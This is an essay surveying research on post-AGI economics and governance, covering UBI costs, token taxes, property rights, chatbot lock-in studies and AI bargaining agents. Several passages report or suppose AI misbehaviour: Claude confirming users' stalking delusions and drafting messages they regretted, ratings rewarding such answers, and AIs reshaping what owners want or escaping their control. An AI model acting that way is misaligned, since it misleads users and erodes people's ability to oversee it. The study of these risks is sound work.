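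Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share wealth from AI, gave a talk in December that *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* billed as "What would UBI actually entail?" Raymond Douglas took from it that a proper global UBI would be enormously expensive. No transcript or figures from the talk had surfaced by December 2026, but a rough sum gives the scale:

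8.2 billion people × $10 a day × 365 days ≈ $30 trillion a year.

World GDP was about $111 trillion in 2024, so the payment would take about 27% of it. Even so, $10 a day wouldn't cover rent in most rich countries. Researchers at the University of British Columbia estimate that a basic income for the whole world would cost $41.6 trillion, and that paying only people below the poverty line would cost $7.1 trillion (UBC, *Basic income could solve global poverty and stop environmental destruction, study finds*).

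A reader of Douglas's post objected that AI will create so much wealth that even 1% of the AI companies could support everyone on Earth in comfort. The reader guessed that AGI might make physical labour ten times cheaper and mental labour a thousand times cheaper. At today's prices, the companies' total profits would have to be about 27 times current world GDP for 1% of them to cover the $30 trillion. If the things people need became ten times cheaper, total profits of 2.7 times current GDP would be enough. Both are possible with very fast growth, but either would require an economy very different from today's.

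Douglas conceded that growth alone might make the payment affordable. The reply was that paying for it would still take some mix of massive growth and massive taxes, and that timing makes the politics hard. A scheme set up early has to survive the transition, but if governments wait, people will have to win one when they no longer have much leverage.

Smaller schemes look more feasible. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a plan in which AI companies promise to give away much of any profit on the order of 1% of world GDP. Even if they gave away all of it, each person in the world would get only about 37 cents a day, which helps explain why the plan starts with the poorest. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for planning a global dividend system now.

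Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP without new taxes. In a growth model where machines take over tasks one by one, AI would need about five to six times the productivity of existing automation. Nayebi adds that this threshold drops sharply if the public owns about a third of AI profits. The result is encouraging for countries that have such profits to share, but it does little for countries with no claim on them.

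### Depending on a state that no longer needs its citizens

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *Intelligence Curse*, asks why a state that had the money for a basic income would go on paying it once it needed its citizens' work even less than rentier states do. Under a basic income, the state funds its citizens instead of being funded by them. People who live on a government payment have no threat comparable to a taxpayer's threat to stop paying.

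People could live very comfortably on a larger payment and still have no way to resist a cut. Laine regards democracy as the best thing in their favour, but only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Laine concludes that people should secure the state's lasting goodwill while they still have leverage.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose that governments tax tokens before they lose all incentive to do so. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies already bill by them. A 10% tax would add ten cents to every dollar billed. Governments would collect it where the customer is, so a country without AI companies or data centres would also get revenue, and companies couldn't escape the tax by moving their servers. Irwin and colleagues note that British wages stagnated from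 about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly, so a technology that eventually benefits workers can leave their wages flat for decades.

Collecting the tax would be difficult. A company could under-report its tokens, so the firms that run the data centres would check the count from outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the audits would work at present. A firm that ran its own copy of a freely available model could avoid the billing system. The United States has also threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and might do the same over this tax.

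The proposal exempts AI sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. But a firm that replaces its clerks with AI is a business customer, so much of the automation that costs people their wages might go untaxed. The proposal doesn't promise a global basic income, and its revenue would fall far short of funding one. Raising $30 trillion from a 10% tax would require $300 trillion of taxable sales.

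Even a token tax that worked would leave the state dependent on AI. Because it would tax consumption, its revenue would still depend on people's spending, but if most of that spending came from government payments, the state would be collecting its own money back. Passing the law early helps only if later governments find it hard to repeal.

### Whether property would protect people

People who owned shares in AI companies wouldn't need the government to vote them an income every year. David Duvenaud's summary of the best plan available after the first workshop included the hope that property rights hold. There is a serious argument that owners would do very well.

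Laine expects capital to matter more than ever after AGI. Money is currently bad at buying talent, because an investor may not recognise the best engineer, and the engineer may not want to work for the investor. After AGI, anyone with enough money could run copies of an AI as good as that engineer. People who already had capital could turn it into almost any result they wanted, while people without it could no longer work their way up. Laine most fears that society would become permanently static, even if it were rich.

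Philip Trammell's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives another reason for wealth to concentrate. It cites Thomas Piketty's evidence that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010, partly because big funds can hire better managers. This difference in returns has a limited effect on who earns what while most income comes from work, but it would affect nearly all income if labour's share fell towards zero.

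Beren Millidge thinks that even the owners would lose their position. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge compares people living on AI profits to the landed aristocracies that dominated most societies before industrialisation. These aristocracies owned most of the capital, ran the governments, and were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Within one or two centuries they had little influence, and in many countries they lost it peacefully.

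Millidge gives several reasons. The valuable form of capital changed from farmland to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms. Landowners couldn't buy a share of every new firm, just as a saver with an index fund today doesn't own part of every start-up. They also couldn't tell what a factory on their land would earn, so they couldn't charge a rent that captured all the profit. And shareholders seldom control the managers who run a company day to day, a problem that would get worse if the managers were AIs that thought faster than the owners.

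Small losses of ownership compound. If people lost 1% of their remaining share to AIs in each round of investment, they would own half of everything after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value in practice, and if they kept only half their share each round, they would own less than a thousandth after ten rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. People might still live far better than they do now, as a minor rich person today lives better than a medieval lord, so their disempowerment would be relative.

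Readers of a reposted version, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors. Britain had 322 English and Scottish peers in 1707, while Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles later in the century, and many families lost their land to revolution, conquest or reform. Those cases weaken the comparison with peaceful economic decline, but they give people even more reason not to rely on property rights.

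One reader argued more convincingly that if people solve alignment, their AIs will work to enrich them, as if every factory owner and worker in 1800 had been devoted to the local lord. People would then lose much less of what they own. The December workshop assumed that people can align AI, and under that assumption Millidge's argument is much weaker. The objection applies only to people who own capital, though, because an AI loyal to its owner does nothing for a neighbour who has none.

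### What economists may be taking for granted

In a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit argued that most economic models of a world after AGI contain unnoticed assumptions from the human economy. Most assume, for example, that ownership is secure. In practice, a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or company, and it holds only while somebody has the power and the will to enforce it. Shareholders therefore depend on the state even if they never receive a government payment.

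The models also assume that people are the consumers. If AIs owned capital and spent it on their own goals, output could grow enormously while people got none of it. Korinek likewise told the December meeting that an economy could run well without human demand.

Economists usually treat people's preferences as fairly stable, too. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AIs to five-year-olds among adults. Parents can change what a child wants by persuasion or by explaining the consequences, and children understand too little to bargain with adults as equals. The law therefore restricts what adults may do to them. People might need similar protection from AIs, which would fit awkwardly with economic theories that start from free choice. Without that protection, an owner might willingly sign away property on the advice of an AI that had shaped what the owner wanted.

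Another problem for models of competition is how to count the competitors, since an AI can copy itself, split or merge with another. *The Artificial Self* (2026) bears on the same question of what counts as one AI. The answer would matter if, for example, each AI were entitled to an equal share of a public dividend, because one that made a thousand copies of itself might claim a thousand shares.

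Copying also weakens the argument from comparative advantage, which some economists expect to keep people employed alongside better machines. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour spent typing is an hour lost to legal work. But the lawyer has only so many hours, whereas a busy AI can start another copy. The only added cost is running that copy, which limits what a person can earn.

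Kulveit notes that comparative advantage would still hold if wages were one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that wage, a slow human worker might be more trouble than the work is worth. Restrepo agrees that comparative advantage won't reserve bottleneck work for humans, but expects compute to stay scarce enough to support wages. They disagree largely about how cheap another AI copy would be.

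Kulveit illustrates the combined effect with a sum. If a model rests on ten assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6% of possible worlds. This treats the assumptions as independent. If they tended to be true together, the figure could be as high as 60%, and if some contradicted others, which Kulveit says happens in the worst cases, it could be lower still. The sum is a warning about stacking assumptions, and it can't measure how unreliable any particular model is.

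One reader was disappointed that the essay gave no clear example of a conclusion that fails once AIs become consumers or influence what people want. Forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share still seemed to the reader to hold. Kulveit replied by naming two targets of his criticism, Trammell's essay and a paper in which the economist Daron Acemoglu predicts only a tiny boost to growth from AI. He put the chance that the central assumptions hold at about one in a hundred for Trammell's essay and one in a thousand for Acemoglu's paper, and named Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake.

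The reader was right about the labour share, since nothing on Kulveit's list would make human work scarce again. The criticism is a much stronger objection to forecasts that people will keep their property and live on the proceeds. An economist who largely agreed with Kulveit blamed the profession's incentives, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and that publishing papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare".

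## Proposals for keeping human influence over culture and government

Owners would have to lose some control over their own judgement before they signed away their property on an AI's advice. Two studies connected with the workshops looked for signs that chatbots already affect what people believe and do.

### Evidence from chatbot users

Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University spoke at the first workshop about culture lock-in, in which a feedback loop between humans and AI entrenches a belief, value or practice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe how the loop could work in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A chatbot learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who take it for an independent source and grow more confident in those opinions. The next version of the chatbot then learns from what those users write.

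Their mathematical model has one chatbot and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also hears the chatbot's estimate. The chatbot gives each person's view a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the chatbot's view a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. The group settles permanently on a wrong answer if

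(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, people count their early errors again faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, far smaller weights would be enough, but people tend to give each person less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot gave each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), so that their weights added up to 1, the condition would become *λ*₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

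Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority summarised the group's opinions and passed them back as expertise. In one run, opinions about a Supreme Court justice's legacy began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on three other topics also ended near an extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated ones were told to consult the authority and never came across new facts.

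For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. If lock-in were under way, this variety should fall, and fall faster whenever a newly trained version came into use.

Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three testable version changes. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. Those two drops were each about a seventh of the standard deviation that the analysis left unexplained.

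What people ask a chatbot about is also only indirect evidence of what they believe. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred, and suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers for some users. Even a firmly established drop would be only an early sign of lock-in, since the lost views might come back.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined individual conversations instead. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025.

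The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts what people valued, so they mostly rated the potential for such harm.

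| What the study looked for | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% on society and culture, and under 1% on software |

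In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and then regretted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The figures are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" counted as agreeing with "moderate". A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce most of the 0.076% by itself. But the study probably also missed many cases of actual harm, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to tell it.

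Users' ratings may matter more for a whole society. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its AI to maximise ratings might therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic's model of user preferences neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers on a set of test prompts. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

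Neither study measured whether people are losing influence over institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with other people who use AI. If those who rely on it heavily do better at work but produce things that don't reflect their values, the economy and culture could drift from what people want even while people still nominally do the work.

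### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his co-authors, proposes regularly measuring AI's share of GDP, the number of major corporate decisions AIs make, and how much popular content people still create. It also proposes tracking how complex laws have become, since voters can't easily influence laws they don't understand.

Governments could collect some of these figures, but AI companies hold the conversation records. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could repeat the study. Measuring costs a company little, so competition alone needn't end it, but few companies will volunteer embarrassing figures unless their rivals have to publish theirs too.

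Good measurements of AI could help governments decide what to limit. At the first workshop, Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens. Schaeffer noted the features of AI that Barez considers politically dangerous: it can take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions nobody can inspect, make decisions without human involvement, and act too fast for democratic oversight.

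Suppose a government used AI to search everyone's bank records and freeze suspects' accounts. The account holders couldn't find out why, no clerk could refuse the order, and the money would be out of reach before a court heard the case. A law could require an official to justify and sign each order. Such a law would limit the government's own power, so citizens would need to get it passed while they still had leverage. It might then survive foreign competition fairly well, because freezing innocent people's accounts gives a state little advantage over its rivals. Limits on AI in the army or in industry would put a state at a much greater disadvantage.

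Beatrice Erkers's tool-AI scenario places this costlier kind of limit on AI that acts on its own. A hospital could use AI to read scans, for example, but couldn't let it run the wards. Institutions would still need people, so people would keep much of their implicit influence over institutions.

Such an agreement would be hard to sustain. Kulveit and his co-authors regard most limits as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries accepted the agreement, the strongest economies might be those where people had the least influence. The tool-AI scenario therefore depends on countries being able to detect cheating and make it unprofitable.

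### Giving people better tools

Erkers's other scenario, d/acc, needs less agreement between countries. Its supporters want to speed up decentralised technologies, especially those that help people defend themselves. A town that can detect a new virus early is safer whether or not its neighbours do the same, so competition may encourage such investments. But decentralisation can also spread dangerous capabilities, which Stephen Casper discussed at the same workshop in a talk on powerful models that anyone can download. Better defences also don't give governments or employers a new reason to need people.

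Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation wants to upgrade democratic institutions to withstand pressure from AI development. His suggestions include AI delegates, which would represent people in discussions they have no time to follow, and new ways for large groups to coordinate.

Early versions of such tools already exist. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, an account of a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, describes a debate system called Habermolt, in which an AI agent argues for each user's views. In Japan, citizens can describe a problem to a political party called Team Mirai through a chatbot, and AI drafts a policy proposal. If enough people support it, the party's legislators may submit it to parliament. Team Mirai won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7% of the vote.

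People who let an AI speak for them in this way may end up supporting things they don't believe, a risk that Sharma and colleagues identified. Both projects try to guard against this. Habermolt's users can read and correct what their agents have said, and Team Mirai receives a summary only after the citizen confirms that it is accurate. These checks take time, though, and saving time is the main reason to use a delegate.

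Many of Team Mirai's bills are small, such as one to extend HPV vaccination to men. The party takes no position on divisive issues and acts on them only with consensus. The question of who should own the AI companies would be very divisive, so the method may help least with the issues that most affect people's influence.

Participants in Seoul were doubtful too. In a closing poll of 33 statements, they agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail once they face real political incentives. Even if a delegate represents someone perfectly, a government that doesn't need that person can ignore the delegate.

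### Bargaining through AI agents

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes a much larger role for AI delegates. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and was due to speak about it at the Berkeley meeting. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people could settle many conflicts privately, without regulation.

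Suppose a diesel truck could save $4 by cutting through a street where ten households would each put up with the fumes for 30 cents. Nobody would spend an hour negotiating over $3, so the council either bans trucks or lets them all through. AI agents could instantly agree on a $3 payment, leaving everyone better off. If the shortcut saved only $2, the truck would take another route. Krier imagines similar bargains over noise, new buildings and smoking, and thinks agents for thousands of residents could immediately unite against a polluting factory.

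One person can spoil such a bargain by demanding too much. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, Krier would have the owners privately enter the lowest price they would accept. Software would then make the developer a single offer, with the same payment for every owner. Krier thinks owners would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the owner who asks for the most can gain. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth wants $30,000. The developer would have to pay each of them $30,000, or $300,000 in total. If the developer would pay up to $450,000, the tenth owner can claim to want $40,000 and get it. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but also penalise people who really are that attached to their homes.

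The result also depends on who holds the rights at the start. If the truck's operator has a right to use the street, the households must pay to keep the truck away, and poor households may be unable to afford that. Krier leaves the initial assignment of rights to democratic politics. He also proposes public funding so that everyone can have an agent, and would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments.

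Individuals could adopt these agents because they are useful, without waiting for a treaty. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents, but the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that people don't always notice bad advice. Switching may also be difficult if an agent works only inside one company's shop. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, concludes that much depends on whether agents operate within one platform or across several.

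The greater difficulty is that even an excellent agent needs something to bargain with, and people without wages would have only property and legal rights that depend on the state. Krier accepts that rulers can break their promises because no higher authority can enforce them. He answers that public records and automatic audits would make abuses easier to see and so more politically damaging to rulers. But the damage would be small if citizens no longer had any way to punish the government.

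A reader of the essay added that some obstacles to bargaining are useful. The effort of writing a job application shows that the applicant wants the job, and AI has made it easy to send hundreds. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* objects to Krier's focus on personal agents and to the implication that people must wait for AGI, when many tools for better coordination could be built now. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, likewise treats bargaining costs as already falling.

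Ivan Vendrov, who was on the December line-up, has a related idea called supercooperation. He and Krier both hope that decentralised AI agents will help people understand each other, bargain easily and resolve conflicts. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment inspired by both, in which agents introduce people with common interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Success would be encouraging, but the participants presumably want to get along, so it would provide little evidence about bargaining with a state or an AI that could do without them.

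### Aligning whole systems

Duvenaud told the Seoul workshop that the goal is to align civilisation itself, and put the odds of things going well at about one in five. At the first workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AIs acting on good values. Future models trained on internet text might learn from these examples, much as children learn from moral fables, and behave well by default.

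Anyone could contribute examples to Steinhardt's plan, and AI developers would get them free. Competition gives developers little reason to remove the examples, because a well-behaved model needn't be less capable. But others could publish bad examples, and a company could change a model's behaviour in later training. The plan would also deliberately use part of the loop that Qiu studied. If a few people wrote most of the examples, they might lock in their own values. Even a model with excellent values could work for a company that no longer needed people.

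Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute wants to align AI together with the institutions that develop and use it. He doubts that lists of preferences or written instructions capture values well. For example, a record that someone chose an app over a book every night doesn't show that they wish they read more. A company could build an AI that could detect that wish, but managers whose pay depended on hours of use would have little reason to let the AI act on it. Lowe's approach would require companies to change both the AI and the managers' incentives. A company that did this alone might lose revenue to its rivals, so regulators or customers would probably need to reward the change.

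Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, suggested learning from corporations, which also need constraints to keep them working for the public good. Corporate law has a long record of attempts to impose such constraints, including many failures, though it deals with organisations that still need people to run them.

Krier's agents are meant to put people on a more equal footing. Richard Ngo instead expected future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, so he proposed aiming for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parent and child. Kulveit uses the comparison with children less hopefully, to warn how easily AIs could change what people want.

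People who lost their economic value would need the kind of care a good parent gives a child who has nothing to trade. But human parents evolved to care about their children, and relatives, teachers and courts can step in when parents don't. Children also grow up, whereas people might remain dependent on AIs forever. An audience member asked Ngo where the love and care would come from. Ngo answered that an earlier version of the idea had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted, and that combining it with modern ideas of equality would take a lot more work. Unless there is a source of care, the arrangement depends on the goodwill of whoever is strongest, and rivals who devoted no resources to care might overtake them.

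### Whether one aligned superintelligence would be enough

If people could build a superintelligence that reliably pursued what was good for them, it might keep the peace, share out wealth and restrain locusts by itself, and delegates, treaties and bargaining clubs would seem unnecessary. This objection assumes only slightly more about alignment than the December workshop did.

Krier thinks a single AI would repeat the mistake of central planners, who can't know what each household knows about its own needs. That argument is weaker against an AI that could talk to every household at once, as Krier's own agents would. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) raises another doubt, which is that an AI that learns to solve problems alone treats the world as fixed, even though people and other AIs will change their behaviour in response to it. This is a reason to train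 AI differently, but it doesn't rule out a single AI that has learned to cooperate.

Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* describes civilisation as already a superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions. It also describes civilisation as aligned with human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. On this view, the effort that would go into one aligned AGI could go into improving civilisation instead. But if Kulveit and his co-authors are right that civilisation has served people partly because it depended on them, its record offers limited reassurance.

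A better reply is that one superintelligence would concentrate power. Someone would have to decide what it wanted, and if they chose badly, no rival state, company or AI could correct the mistake. With many agents, as Krier points out, one failure needn't be a catastrophe for everyone. The objection also conflicts with the workshops' multipolar premise. A world run by one superintelligence could still come about, though, and the institutions proposed at the workshops would then survive only as long as the superintelligence or its controller chose to keep them.
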